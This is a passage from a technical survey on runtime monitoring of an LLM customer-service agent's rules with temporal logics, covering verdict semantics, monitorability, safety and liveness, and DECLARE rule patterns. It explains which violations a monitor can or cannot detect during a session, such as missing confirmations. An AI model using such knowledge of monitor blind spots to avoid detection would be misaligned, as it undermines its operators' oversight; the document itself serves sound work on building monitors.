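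De Giacomo and colleagues also show that LDLf can express the verdicts. For any rule and any verdict, such as "permanently violated", there is an LDLf formula that is true on exactly the prefixes where the rule has that verdict. A company can then write a rule about the verdict on another rule, for example that a supervisor must review the session once the logging rule is permanently violated.

### The three rules, event by event

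The table gives the verdicts on the refund agent's three rules after each event of the session. The four-valued rows use LTLf terms. The RV-LTL verdicts are equivalent in every cell, with "presumably true" for currently satisfied, "presumably false" for currently violated, and "true" and "false" for the permanent verdicts.

| Rule | Reading | 0: lookup | 1: approve | 2: refund | 3: lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
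| Approval | LTL3 | inconclusive | true | true | true |
| | four-valued | currently satisfied | permanently satisfied | permanently satisfied | permanently satisfied |
| Confirmation | LTL3 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| | four-valued | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated |
| Logging, strong next | LTL3 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | false |
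| | four-valued | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently violated | permanently violated |
| Logging, weak next | LTL3 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | false |
| | four-valued | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | permanently violated |

The four-valued reading adds the most information for the confirmation rule. The LTL3 verdict on this rule stays the same for the whole session, while the four-valued verdict changes at the refund and would change back if the agent sent a confirmation as its fifth event.

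The two versions of the logging rule give different verdicts only immediately after the refund. With strong next, the rule is currently violated at that point, even though the agent has had no chance to log anything yet. This happens after every refund, however reliable the agent is, so an operator who treats "currently violated" as an alarm will get the kind of false alarms that Bauer and colleagues introduced LTL3 to avoid. It is better to read the verdict as a note that the agent still has something to do.

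The table also contains a counterexample to a claim by Amjad and colleagues that a safety property can never be presumably false. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows in some bad prefix. The claim is correct for the approval rule and for the logging rule with weak next. The logging rule with strong next is also a safety property, but it is presumably false after the refund because strong next is false in LTLf when there is no next event, even though the trace is not yet a bad prefix.

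### Does the run go on forever?

Whether continuations are finite or infinite affects what a monitor can conclude about some formulas, though not about the three rules. Researchers disagree about which continuations a monitor should consider.

Amjad and colleagues argue for infinite continuations because they regard the system's behavior as infinite and only the observation as finite. The system may keep running after the monitor stops watching. They therefore think LTLf, which is about completed traces, does not fit a monitor, whose trace is inherently incomplete. De Giacomo and colleagues have business processes in mind, such as the handling of an insurance claim, where each case should eventually reach one of several planned end states. A monitor of such a case sees the beginning of a finite trace whose remainder is unknown, so verdicts based on infinite continuations would take into account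 futures that cannot occur.

The simplest formula on which the two approaches differ is X true, which means "there is a next event". After the first event, LTL3 and RV-LTL both already give the verdict "true", because every infinite continuation has a second event. In the four-valued reading of LTLf with strong next, the formula is currently violated, because the run may be over, and it becomes permanently satisfied only when a second event arrives. Bauer and colleagues see no reason for any verdict but "true" here, because they treat a monitored run as certain to continue.

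The two approaches can even give opposite verdicts. The formula F last, "the trace ends eventually", is true on every finite trace and false on every infinite one. After the first event, its verdict is therefore "permanently satisfied" in the approach of De Giacomo and colleagues and "false" in LTL3.

Few companies would write either formula as a rule for an agent, but the same disagreement affects the rulebook from the previous section in which confirmations and log entries each require the other, so that no finite session with a refund can comply. If sessions end, the refund permanently violates the rulebook, and a monitor can report this at once. If only infinite continuations count, the agent can still comply by alternating between confirmations and log entries forever, so the verdict stays inconclusive as long as the agent follows the rules about order. RV-LTL would report "presumably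 false" after the refund, which correctly describes the open duty but does not show that no finite session can fulfill it.

Amjad and colleagues point out that the infinite reading has the advantage of a progress assumption, which guarantees that another event will follow any finite observation. A monitor can therefore always decide a rule such as X log at the second event. If the run may stop at any time, a monitor that has seen one event may wait forever for the second.

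The finite reading seems the better choice for a customer-service session, because the session ends and the company wants to know what the verdict would be if it ended now. The infinite reading suits a monitor that treats everything an agent does during its deployment as one trace with no planned end. RV-LTL mixes the two, using infinite continuations for its definite verdicts and a run that stops at once for its presumptive ones. Amjad and colleagues call this combination ad hoc, and their main example against it is a flashing light.

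### The flashing light

Suppose a light alternates between on and off, starting with on, and a monitor checks the rule GF on, which requires the light to be on infinitely often. The light obeys this rule, but no finite prefix can establish or refute it, so RV-LTL gives only presumptive verdicts. It takes these from LTLf, where GF on is true exactly when the light is on at the last position. The verdict is therefore presumably true after the first event, presumably false after the second, and continues to alternate forever.

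O'Connor and Wickström (2022) had raised the same objection, using the example of a web application whose menu must never stay disabled forever. Their tool, Quickstrom, tests web applications by clicking through them at random. If a test ends while the menu is disabled, RV-LTL reports a presumable violation, and the developers have to investigate a fault that does not exist.

How damaging this is depends on what a presumptive verdict means. Bauer and colleagues describe it as a prediction that the system will presumably obey or violate the rule once it has stabilized. A verdict that flips at every event is useless as a prediction. But if the verdict only describes how the rule would stand if the run stopped now, the flips are correct. They can also be useful. When an agent confirms each refund immediately, before paying the next, the verdict on the confirmation rule also flips at every event,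 and the flips show whether a customer is still waiting.

For those who want a forecast, or at least a steadier verdict, there are several alternatives. O'Connor and Wickström's is QuickLTL, in which the author of a rule adds a number to each temporal operator. The number is the minimum count of events that Quickstrom must examine before it settles for a presumptive answer. The rule about the menu becomes

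G₁₀₀ F₅ enabled

and tells the tool to check at least 100 positions, and at each of them to allow at least five for the menu to become enabled. The definitions use a third next operator, "required next", written Xʳ below. It has no default value at the end of a trace. If there is no next event, the tool has to produce one by clicking on something.

F₀ φ = φ ∨ Xˢ F₀ φ

Fₙ₊₁ φ = φ ∨ Xʳ Fₙ φ

G₀ φ = φ ∧ Xʷ G₀ φ

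Gₙ₊₁ φ = φ ∧ Xʳ Gₙ φ

The operator unfolds with required next while the number is above zero, and afterwards with the same next operators as in LTLf. A test that would have ended with the menu disabled now continues, and the false report disappears as long as the menu is enabled again within five events. Using QuickLTL rules, O'Connor and Wickström found faults in more than a third of the available implementations of TodoMVC, a to-do list that programmers use to compare web frameworks. The method suits testing better than monitoring, because a tester can always produce another event by clicking again, while a monitor has to wait for the customer-service agent to produce one, which may never happen.

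*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) adapts robust LTL to finite prefixes. Robust LTL replaces the single verdict with four bits that stand for increasingly severe violations. For the rule G stable, which requires a drone to always fly stably, the bits record whether the drone is stable always, from some point on, infinitely often, and at least once. On a prefix, each bit is 1 or 0 if all infinite continuations agree on it, and "?" otherwise. A drone that wobbles at takeoff gets 0???, and when it steadies the verdict improves to 0??1. In LTL3 the verdict would be "false" from the first wobble onwards.

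A bit that has become 0 or 1 never changes again, so the verdict on the flashing light cannot flip. The verdict for GF on is ???? until the light first comes on and ???1 from then on. This stable verdict carries little information, because the final 1 means only that the light has been on at least once. The verdict on the confirmation rule is no more informative. It becomes ???1 at the first lookup, where the condition holds because there is no refund, and stays ???1 for the rest of the session, whether or not a refund is awaiting confirmation.

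Mascle and colleagues use the formulas from Bauer and colleagues' experiments to support their method. For 44% of these formulas, there is a prefix after which LTL3 stays inconclusive however the run continues, while in robust LTL it is always still possible to settle at least one bit. As in the light example, that bit may be the least informative of the four. The result can also depend on how a rule is written, since the negation of `GF on` gets `????` on every prefix.

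Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, suggest splitting a rule into a part that finite prefixes can decide and a part they cannot, and monitoring each separately. They leave the details to future work. This would not help with the flashing light or the confirmation rule, because no finite prefix can break either, so neither has a decidable part to separate.

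*A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) comes closest to a real forecast. Its five verdicts are the four of RV-LTL plus "inconclusive". As Mascle and colleagues explain, the method counts how many more events it would take to satisfy or violate the specification and compares the two numbers. It then checks whether the events so far support the prediction, and returns "inconclusive" if they give no clear indication or support both outcomes. Chai and Schlingloff had proposed a different five-valued LTL in 2014, for distributed systems.

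Past behavior is reasonable evidence of what a light with a fixed rhythm will do next, but weaker evidence of what an agent will do. A session with a single refund has no earlier confirmations to predict from, and an agent that has promptly confirmed fifty refunds can still forget the next one. For a customer waiting for confirmation, "currently violated" is the more useful verdict because it shows that the confirmation is still missing.

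## Which rules can be decided before the run ends?

In the refund session, the approval and logging rules received definite verdicts within four events. The confirmation rule received none, and under LTL3 it would not have received one however long the chat had lasted. This difference depends on the form of the rules, so a company can work out which verdicts a monitor can give before deploying it. Most of the theory concerns infinite traces, so it needs some adjustment for sessions that end.

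### Safety, guarantee and liveness

In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement on programs. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later defined both exactly in terms of prefixes. They treat a property as a set of infinite traces, such as all traces that satisfy a given formula. Every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, which no continuation can turn into a satisfying trace, so each violation becomes certain at a particular event. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so every finite prefix has a continuation that satisfies it.

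A third class consists of guarantee properties, also called co-safety properties. Every trace that satisfies a guarantee property has a good prefix. F confirm is an example, because once the agent sends a confirmation, the formula stays satisfied whatever the agent does next. A formula is a safety property exactly when its negation is a guarantee property, since the bad prefixes of a formula are the good prefixes of its negation.

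Amjad and colleagues point out that guarantee properties also fit Lamport's informal description of liveness, and some writers use "liveness" in that sense. The two classes overlap but are not the same. F confirm belongs to both, but (¬refund) U approve is only a guarantee property, because a refund as the first event is a bad prefix.

The approval rule, (¬refund) W approve, is a safety property. Any trace that violates it contains a refund with no approval at or before that position, and the prefix ending in this refund is bad. The rule is not a guarantee property, because an endless series of lookups satisfies it even though the agent could pay an unapproved refund at any time. If the company writes U instead of W, the rule becomes a guarantee property, because every trace that satisfies it has an approval at some position. It is no longer a safety property, because the endless lookups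 violate it without any bad prefix.

The logging rule is also a safety property, because a refund followed by anything other than a log entry is a bad prefix. The confirmation rule is a liveness property, because the agent can always still send the confirmation.

*A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) notes that deciding whether an LTL formula is a safety property is PSPACE-complete. Often, though, the form of the formula is enough to tell. Once all negations have been moved inward to the atomic propositions, the formula is a safety property if its only temporal operators are X, G and W, and a guarantee property if they are X, F and U. The logging rule becomes G(¬refund ∨ X log), which meets the first condition. The confirmation rule becomes G(¬refund ∨ F confirm), which meets neither condition because it mixes G with F.

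A formula can fail the test and still be a safety property. For example, G(lookup ∨ F false) contains an F, but F false is never true, so the formula means G lookup. Every safety formula that fails the test has an equivalent that passes. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022) give a self-contained proof of this in *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages*, using an operator called "release" that can define both G and W.

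According to an older result, LTL can express a safety property only if some formula Gα expresses it, where α refers only to the present and the past. For the approval rule, α is "if this event is a refund, an approval has already occurred." For the logging rule, α is "if the previous event was a refund, this one is a log entry." A monitor can therefore check a safety rule at each new event by looking only at that event and earlier ones.

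### Splitting a rule into two parts

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, the two parts are:

- S, the set of traces that have no bad prefix for P
- L, the set of traces that satisfy P or have a bad prefix for P

The proof has three steps.

1. The intersection of S and L is P. A trace in both sets has no bad prefix, so it can be in L only by satisfying P. Conversely, a trace that satisfies P has no bad prefix and is therefore in both sets.
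2. S is a safety property. A trace outside S has a bad prefix for P, and every other continuation of that prefix is outside S for the same reason.
3. L is a liveness property. If a prefix is bad for P, all its continuations are in L. If it is not bad, some continuation satisfies P and is therefore in L.

Amjad and colleagues first prove the dual theorem, that every property is the union of a guarantee property and a property without good prefixes. They then take complements to get the original theorem.

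The formula (¬refund) U approve splits into a safety part S, which is the approval rule with W, and a liveness part L, which is F(approve ∨ refund) if every event is of exactly one kind. Together they require that an approval or a refund occur at some point and that the first such event be an approval. A monitor can detect every violation of S but none of L, so if the company uses U, its monitor will catch unapproved refunds but can never report that an approval failed to arrive.

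### Three senses of "monitorable"

Monitors can also reach verdicts on some rules that are neither safety nor guarantee properties. Researchers call a rule monitorable if a monitor can decide it from finite observation, but Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, note that the term has several competing definitions. Amjad and colleagues rank three of them by strength.

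**Weak monitorability** requires only that the rule have at least one good or bad prefix. An example is

X approve ∨ GF lookup

If the second event is an approval, the rule is true. Otherwise, the rule depends entirely on whether the agent looks up orders infinitely often, which no finite prefix can determine. After "lookup, lookup", a monitor will therefore never reach a verdict. Bauer and colleagues call such a prefix ugly, meaning that neither the prefix nor any finite continuation of it is good or bad.

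An undecided prefix is not always ugly. After a single lookup, the approval rule is undecided, but the next event may decide it. This distinction is useful for programs that run a separate monitor for each order or customer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* that such a program can safely delete any monitor that has read an ugly prefix, which saves memory and time.

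**BLS monitorability**, named after Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, requires that the rule have no ugly prefixes. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation must still lead to a verdict.

All safety properties meet this condition. If a prefix is not good for a safety property, some continuation violates the property and so has a bad prefix. Every longer prefix of that continuation is also bad, so the original prefix can be extended to a bad one. The same argument, with "good" and "bad" swapped, shows that guarantee properties meet the condition too.

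Bauer and colleagues show that BLS monitorability extends further with the formula

((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p

This is the general form of the formula that went through all four verdicts in the previous section, with p for lookup, q for confirm and r for approve. It is not a guarantee property, because an agent that only ever looks up orders satisfies it, but no prefix of that run is good. It is not a safety property either. An agent that only ever sends confirmations violates it, but no prefix of that run is bad, because an approval could still arrive at any point. The formula has no ugly prefixes, since an approval makes any undecided prefix good and a refund makes it bad.

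The example shows that monitoring can suit more than safety properties, contrary to what Bauer and colleagues describe as a popular belief. Safety properties do have the advantage that if a monitor never reports a violation on an infinite trace, the trace satisfies the property. With the formula above, the verdict remains inconclusive both for endless lookups, which satisfy the formula, and for endless confirmations, which violate it.

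BLS monitorability is also preserved when a company combines rules by conjunction. If two rules have no ugly prefixes, neither does their conjunction. From any prefix, the agent can reach a verdict on one rule. A "false" verdict settles the conjunction. After a "true" verdict, the agent can reach a verdict on the other rule, which then settles the conjunction. Conjunction does not always preserve weak monitorability. For example, X approve ∨ GF lookup and X ¬approve ∨ GF lookup are both weakly monitorable, but their conjunction is equivalent to GF lookup, which has no good or bad prefixes.

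The definition guarantees only that a verdict remains possible, and the verdict may be of little use. Suppose the company adds an exception to the confirmation rule for sessions in which the chat closes:

F close ∨ G(refund → F confirm)

This rule is BLS monitorable because a close event always makes it true. But true is the only definite verdict the monitor can give, so it will never report a missing confirmation.

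**Strong monitorability** requires that every infinite trace have a good or bad prefix, so that the monitor always reaches a verdict. The formula X log is an example, because the second event decides it. The approval rule is not strongly monitorable, because an endless series of lookups would leave it undecided.

A property is strongly monitorable exactly when it is both a safety property and a guarantee property. A trace that satisfies such a property cannot have a bad prefix, so it must have a good one, and a trace that violates the property must have a bad prefix.

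If there are finitely many kinds of event, every strongly monitorable rule reaches a verdict within some fixed number of events. Otherwise, there would be undecided prefixes of every length. These prefixes would form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point, which by Kőnig's lemma has an infinite path. That path would be a trace on which no verdict ever arrives, contradicting strong monitorability.

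The table applies these definitions to infinite traces with one kind of event per position.

| Rule | Safety | Guarantee | Liveness | Strongest sense of "monitorable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X log | yes | yes | no | strong |
| (¬refund) W approve | yes | no | no | BLS |
| G(refund → X log) | yes | no | no | BLS |
| (¬refund) U approve | no | yes | no | BLS |
| F confirm | no | yes | yes | BLS |
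| ((lookup ∨ confirm) U approve) ∨ G lookup | no | no | no | BLS |
| X approve ∨ GF lookup | no | no | yes | weak |
| G(refund → F confirm) | no | no | yes | none |

The names for these kinds of monitorability vary between papers. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) refers to weak and BLS monitorability as existential and universal Pnueli–Zaks monitorability, after two researchers who studied the idea in 2006. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) uses "strongly monitorable" to mean BLS monitorable, so it applies the term to "eventually a" even though a trace without a would never get a verdict.

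### Why no prefix decides the confirmation rule

The last row of the table covers a very common type of rule, G(request → F response). The confirmation rule is of this type, and the two continuations from the previous section show that it is not weakly monitorable, and so not monitorable in either of the stronger senses. After any prefix, the agent could send confirmations forever, which satisfies the rule, so the prefix is not bad. It could also pay refunds forever, which violates the rule, so the prefix is not good. Since no prefix is good or bad, every prefix is ugly, including the empty one.

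The argument works for any request and response that can each occur forever without the other. More generally, a rule fails to be weakly monitorable exactly when both the rule and its negation are liveness properties, because then neither has a bad prefix. Some liveness properties, such as F confirm, are still weakly monitorable. Adding a deadline, such as requiring a confirmation within five events, would turn the confirmation rule into a safety property.

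### How common are such rules?

Bauer and colleagues tested their monitor generator on formulas that Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett collected for their catalogue of specification patterns. The collection held 447 specifications from practice. Of these, 108 were labeled as LTL, and 97 of those were usable. For 43 of the 97, the generated monitor had a single state and could only report "inconclusive". (A later passage in a manuscript of the paper gives the number as 44.) None of the remaining formulas had an ugly prefix, so a verdict was always still possible for them.

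Chen and colleagues ran the same 97 formulas through their own tool, Monic, and found 42 non-monitorable. Bauer and colleagues, who inspected the monitors by hand, had counted 43 in their 2011 article. The two results differ on only one formula, and when Chen and colleagues examined its monitor, they found that it could report a violation. Monic took 0.07 seconds to check all 97 formulas, so a company can easily check its rules before it deploys a monitor.

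Monic also reports which verdicts are possible. Of the 55 monitorable formulas, 40 can only be found false, 6 can only be found true, and 9 can be found true or false. The refund agent's logging rule can only be found false, while its approval rule can be found true or false. With this information, programmers can avoid writing code that would never run, such as an alarm for a violation of F confirm. It can also expose a mistake in a formula if the formula's author expected both verdicts and Monic finds that only one is possible.

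Dwyer and colleagues collected their formulas for verifying finite-state systems, where rules like G(request → F response) cause no special difficulty because a model checker examines infinite runs. A company's rulebook for an agent may have a quite different share of rules that can't be decided before the run ends. But companies often want requests to get responses, so such rules are likely to appear there too.

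### When every session ends

Once a session has ended, every LTLf rule is either true or false. The remaining question is whether a violation can be detected before then. Xiao and colleagues therefore adapt the definition of safety to finite traces. Under their definition, a rule is a safety property if every violating trace has a permanently violated prefix, counting the complete trace as one of its own prefixes.

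A rule is a safety property on finite traces exactly when its verdict is never "currently violated". If a safety rule fails on a trace, some prefix of that trace already violates it permanently, so the rule also fails on every continuation of the trace and the verdict is permanent. Conversely, if a rule's verdict is never "currently violated", every trace that violates the rule does so permanently, so the rule is a safety property.

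By this test, the approval rule is a safety property, but the confirmation rule is not, since it is currently violated after every refund. Whether the logging rule is a safety property depends on which next operator it uses.

With weak next, G(refund → Xʷ log) fails only if a refund is directly followed by an event that is not a log entry. Later events cannot change this, so the violation is permanent as soon as that event occurs. The rule is therefore a safety property.

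As the table in the previous section shows, G(refund → Xˢ log) with strong next is currently violated right after the refund, but not permanently, because a log entry may still come next. The rule is therefore not a safety property.

On infinite traces this difference disappears, because every refund has a next event and both versions describe the same safety property. On finite traces, the strong version is equivalent to two separate requirements:

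G(refund → Xʷ log) ∧ G(refund → Xˢ true)

The first is the weak version. The second requires only that the session not end with a refund. The agent can always act again after a refund, so no prefix permanently violates the second requirement, which makes it the finite-trace counterpart of a liveness property. The decomposition into safety and liveness therefore works here too. A monitor can detect during the session that the agent did something else instead of logging. If the agent does nothing more after the refund, the monitor can detect the violation only when the session ends.

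The quick test based on a formula's form must also change for finite traces. Cimatti and colleagues prove that their safety fragment captures exactly the safety properties of LTL on finite traces if it drops strong next and keeps weak next.

*Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) describes a different approach, in which a trace satisfies an LTLf formula "on all prefixes" if every nonempty prefix satisfies it. Any formula read this way expresses a safety property, and every safety property that LTL can express can be written this way. This reading does not affect the approval rule or the logging rule with weak next. But if the company applies it to the confirmation rule, the agent can never pay a refund, because the prefix that ends with the refund has no confirmation yet.

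Safety directly benefits companies that check an agent both during and after a session. Xiao and colleagues write each requirement as a contract with two LTLf formulas, an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. For example, the contract may assume that a policy service provides valid authorization data and guarantee that the agent pays refunds only within the authorized limit. During the session, their tool ContrAgent reports a failure when the guarantee is permanently violated but the assumption is not. At the end, it reports a failure if the trace satisfies the assumption but not the guarantee.

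They prove that the two checks agree if the trace satisfies the assumption and the guarantee is a safety property. If the complete trace violates the guarantee, some prefix violates it permanently, because it is a safety property. That prefix cannot permanently violate the assumption, because the complete trace satisfies the assumption, so the online check fails there. Conversely, if a prefix permanently violates the guarantee, the complete trace violates it too.

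The confirmation rule lacks this protection because a missing confirmation becomes a violation only when the session ends. An audit of the logs can therefore find violations that the online check never reported. The result also applies only to verdicts on the same trace. If the online monitor blocks a call, the agent may act differently afterward, and the result does not address whether blocking can prevent a violation.

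### When a run may or may not end

A monitor may have no information about whether the run will end. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) studies properties that contain both finite and infinite traces. It requires a monitor's verdicts to be irrevocable, and calls a property completely monitorable if some monitor correctly reports every satisfaction and every violation. On infinite traces, this corresponds to strong monitorability, which X log and many other rules have. When finite traces are included, the only completely monitorable properties are the one that every trace satisfies and the one that no trace satisfies.

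A run may stop before its first event, so the empty trace is a possible complete run and the monitor must give a verdict on it. That verdict is irrevocable, and every other trace is a continuation of the empty trace, so the same verdict applies to every trace.

Excluding the empty trace would help very little. A run may stop after one event, so the monitor would have to give its final verdict then. Only rules about the first event would be completely monitorable, so even X log would not qualify.

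The result assumes that the monitor receives no signal when the run stops. If the system records the end of a session as an event, the monitor can decide every LTLf rule at that event, as ContrAgent does. The result also covers only complete monitorability. Aceto and colleagues define a weaker notion, partial monitorability, which requires that a monitor never give a wrong verdict and that it detect either all violations or all satisfactions. A monitor for the approval rule can still meet this standard because it can detect every unapproved refund as soon as it happens.

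### Using what is known about the system

All the definitions so far consider every possible continuation, including many that the real system could never produce. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, give the monitor a model of what the operators already know about the system. The monitor then considers only those infinite traces that agree with both the model and the events so far. It has four possible verdicts:

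- true under the assumption, if all these traces satisfy the rule
- false under the assumption, if all of them violate it
- inconclusive, if some satisfy it and others violate it
- out of model, if no such trace exists, which means that the events contradict the assumption

This can make a non-monitorable rule monitorable. Suppose the chat software records a close event when the customer leaves, and the company knows that the agent can neither pay refunds nor send confirmations after that:

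G(close → G(¬refund ∧ ¬confirm))

Under the assumption, the argument that no prefix decides the confirmation rule no longer holds once the chat has closed, because it relied on endless confirmations and refunds. The session "lookup, approve, refund, lookup, close" gets the verdict "false under the assumption", because every continuation that the assumption allows lacks the confirmation. If the agent had confirmed the refund before the close event, the verdict would be "true under the assumption". A close event leads to a verdict from any prefix that fits the assumption, so the rule is now BLS monitorable relative to the assumption. If the company can also assume that every chat eventually closes, a verdict always arrives.

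Assumptions can also produce earlier verdicts. Cimatti and colleagues tested their method on a model of a factory in which a belt carries bottles through three positions. The rule requires any bottle at the last position to contain both ingredients. A monitor that uses the model reports a violation soon after a fault at the first position, because the model implies that the bottle will arrive incomplete, whereas a monitor without it has to wait until the faulty bottle reaches the last position.

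*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) gives an example in which event b must not occur during the first 20 time units. The monitor's observations are too imprecise to show whether b has occurred, so the monitor cannot reach a definite verdict without an assumption about the system. With a suitable assumption, it can conclude at time 16 that the property holds.

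A company can check in advance whether its assumptions are strong enough. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines monitorability relative to a model of the system and an observer who may see only some of its events. A rule is monitorable if every observation the model allows can be continued, within the model, to a point where the observer knows whether the rule holds. The notes show that a program can decide this for LTL rules if the model is a finite automaton over infinite traces. The program builds two monitors, one that detects when the observer knows the rule is true and one that detects when the observer knows it is false. It then checks that a verdict can be reached from every reachable combined state of the two monitors.

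The assumptions in ContrAgent's contracts determine when the agent is responsible for a failure. They do not let the tool reach a verdict on the guarantee any earlier, because it still evaluates the guarantee over all finite continuations, including those that violate the assumption.

A verdict that depends on an assumption is only as reliable as the assumption. Facts about the tools, such as which calls the software accepts after a chat has closed, are a better basis for assumptions than expectations about what the language model will do. But these facts can change. If the company later lets the agent confirm refunds by email after the chat closes, the monitor will still declare the confirmation rule false at the close event, even though a confirmation email may follow. If the email then appears in the trace, the verdict changes to "out of model", and the company learns that its assumption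 no longer holds.

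## How are an agent's permissions and duties written as formulas?

Companies usually write their rules for an agent as prose in a policy document or a prompt. Before a monitor can check the rules, someone has to turn each sentence into a formula. Most sentences about the order of events fit one of a few patterns, and DECLARE, the business-process language mentioned earlier, has a catalogue of these patterns.

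### The DECLARE patterns

A DECLARE template is an LTLf formula with blanks for the names of activities. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) sorts the templates into four groups, including existence templates, which concern one activity, and relation templates, which connect two. The table shows templates with the blanks filled in for a customer-service agent.

| Pattern | Rule for the agent | LTLf formula |
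|---|---|---|
| Absence | Never delete an order. | G ¬delete |
| Existence | Greet the customer at some point. | F greet |
| Absence 2 | Pay at most one refund. | ¬F(refund ∧ Xˢ F refund) |
| Precedence | Pay refunds only after an approval. | (¬refund) W approve |
| Response | Send a confirmation after every refund. | G(refund → F confirm) |
| Alternate response | Confirm each refund before paying the next. | G(refund → Xˢ((¬refund) U confirm)) |
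| Chain response | Log every refund in the very next event. | G(refund → Xˢ log) |
| Not response | Pay no refund after archiving the order. | G(archive → ¬F refund) |
| Responded existence | If you pay a refund, check the customer's identity, before or afterwards. | F refund → F verify |
| Not coexistence | Never both refund and replace an order. | ¬(F refund ∧ F replace) |

Alternate response is the stricter version of the confirmation rule, under which one confirmation can no longer serve for three refunds.

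Precedence and response are easy to confuse in English. "Refunds follow approval" may mean that the agent must not pay a refund without prior approval (precedence), or that it must pay every refund a supervisor approves (response, written G(approve → F refund)). DECLARE calls the conjunction of the two "succession".

Real rulebooks combine several patterns. In a booking process modeled by De Giacomo and colleagues, a customer may pay the registration fee at most once. A customer who pays must later get a ticket and must accept the regulations at some point. No customer may get a ticket before paying, or both get a ticket and cancel the registration.

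In pure LTLf, the formula for a count limit grows with the limit. A limit of two refunds needs another level of nesting, ¬F(refund ∧ Xˢ F(refund ∧ Xˢ F refund)), and the formula for a limit of fifty mentions "refund" fifty-one times. Xiao and colleagues instead have the monitor keep a running count, Cnt(transfer), and write a limit of two transfers as G(Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2), where the comparison is an atomic proposition. They treat amounts the same way, for example by comparing a proposed refund with a limit of $42.

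### Looking back instead of forward

Temporal logic also has operators for the past. O φ ("once φ") is true at position i if φ is true at some k ≤ i. Y φ ("yesterday φ") is true at i if i > 0 and φ is true at i − 1. φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true at i if ψ is true at some k ≤ i and φ is true at every l with k < l ≤ i.

With these operators, the past-time version of the approval rule, which the previous section gave in words, is

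G(refund → O approve)

This is equivalent to (¬refund) W approve.

A company that wants a fresh approval for each refund needs DECLARE's alternate precedence. In the past-time form that *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) uses, the rule is

G(refund → Y((¬refund) S approve))

Going backwards from any refund, one must reach an approval before reaching another refund. The session "approve, refund, refund" satisfies the approval rule but violates this one. With future operators alone, the same rule takes two parts, one for the first refund and one for all later ones:

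((¬refund) W approve) ∧ G(refund → Xʷ((¬refund) W approve))

The past form suits a program that has to allow or refuse a call, because the condition after the arrow has a final value when the agent proposes the refund. Several conditions on the same tool also fit into one readable formula:

G(refund → (O approve ∧ O verify ∧ ¬O archive))

Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a finance agent that must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorization. This rule can be written as G((transfer ∧ large) → O authorize), but one authorization then covers every later transfer. Tying an authorization to a particular transfer requires a rule that quantifies over data. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) adds time windows to the past operators, which would allow a rule that forbids refunds within an hour of a change of bank details.

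In *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) include past operators in the rule language of their evaluation framework, RAS-Eval, because they are useful for conditions on an agent's history. Some systems can only express conditions on the past. One is FORGE, which expresses policies in the query language Datalog and has no temporal operators. Xiao and colleagues point out that a FORGE policy can require an earlier approval but not a later confirmation.

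### Three meanings of "may"

"The agent may pay refunds" can mean that no rule forbids refunds. LTLf has no operator for this kind of permission and doesn't need one, because a formula already separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. Refunds are permitted if at least one acceptable trace contains a refund. The permission therefore adds nothing to the rulebook, but it is a reason to check the other rules together with F refund, as described earlier.

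The precedence pattern expresses the condition in "The agent may pay a refund once a supervisor has approved it". Despite the word "may", the formula prohibits unapproved refunds, but it does not require the agent to pay approved ones.

"The agent may hand the customer over to a human" often means that a handover must remain possible throughout the session, even if none takes place. The formula F handover is too strong because it requires a handover in every session, while leaving the rule out would allow the agent to make a handover impossible.

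No other formula over the recorded events works either. Two sessions could have the same trace (lookup, approve, refund, confirm) even if a human colleague was available throughout the first and the support desk had closed in the second. Every formula would have the same truth value in both sessions, but the option existed only in the first. The company could distinguish these two sessions by recording "desk open" as a further proposition. In general, though, whether an option exists depends on a series of possible later steps and on how other people and systems would respond to them.

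In *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, Zhu and De Giacomo therefore treat this kind of permission as a question about strategies. A strategy chooses the agent's next action on the basis of what its environment has done so far. The paper writes a duty D and a right R as LTLf formulas and assumes a model of the environment. A strategy for D is "right-aware" for R if two conditions hold for every behavior the model allows:

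- The resulting run satisfies D.
- After every prefix of the run, the agent has some strategy that guarantees both D and R from there on.

The agent never has to use that other strategy. In the paper's example, a robot in a circular hallway has the duty to clean room A and the right to recharge its battery. It can reach the room in either direction, but only the route past the charging station leaves enough power to get back to the station afterwards. Only that route is therefore right-aware, even if the robot never recharges.

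Branching-time logics, which describe many possible futures at once, can state that some continuation contains a handover, but that continuation might depend on a colleague answering the phone. Zhu and De Giacomo's requirement is stronger, since the agent must be able to bring about R however the environment behaves within the model.

To find a right-aware strategy, a program first computes all the states from which the agent can guarantee both D and R. It then looks for a way to fulfill D without leaving those states. Such a strategy exists exactly when the agent can guarantee both from the start. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the computation can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formulas, but finding a strategy for the duty alone is already that hard.

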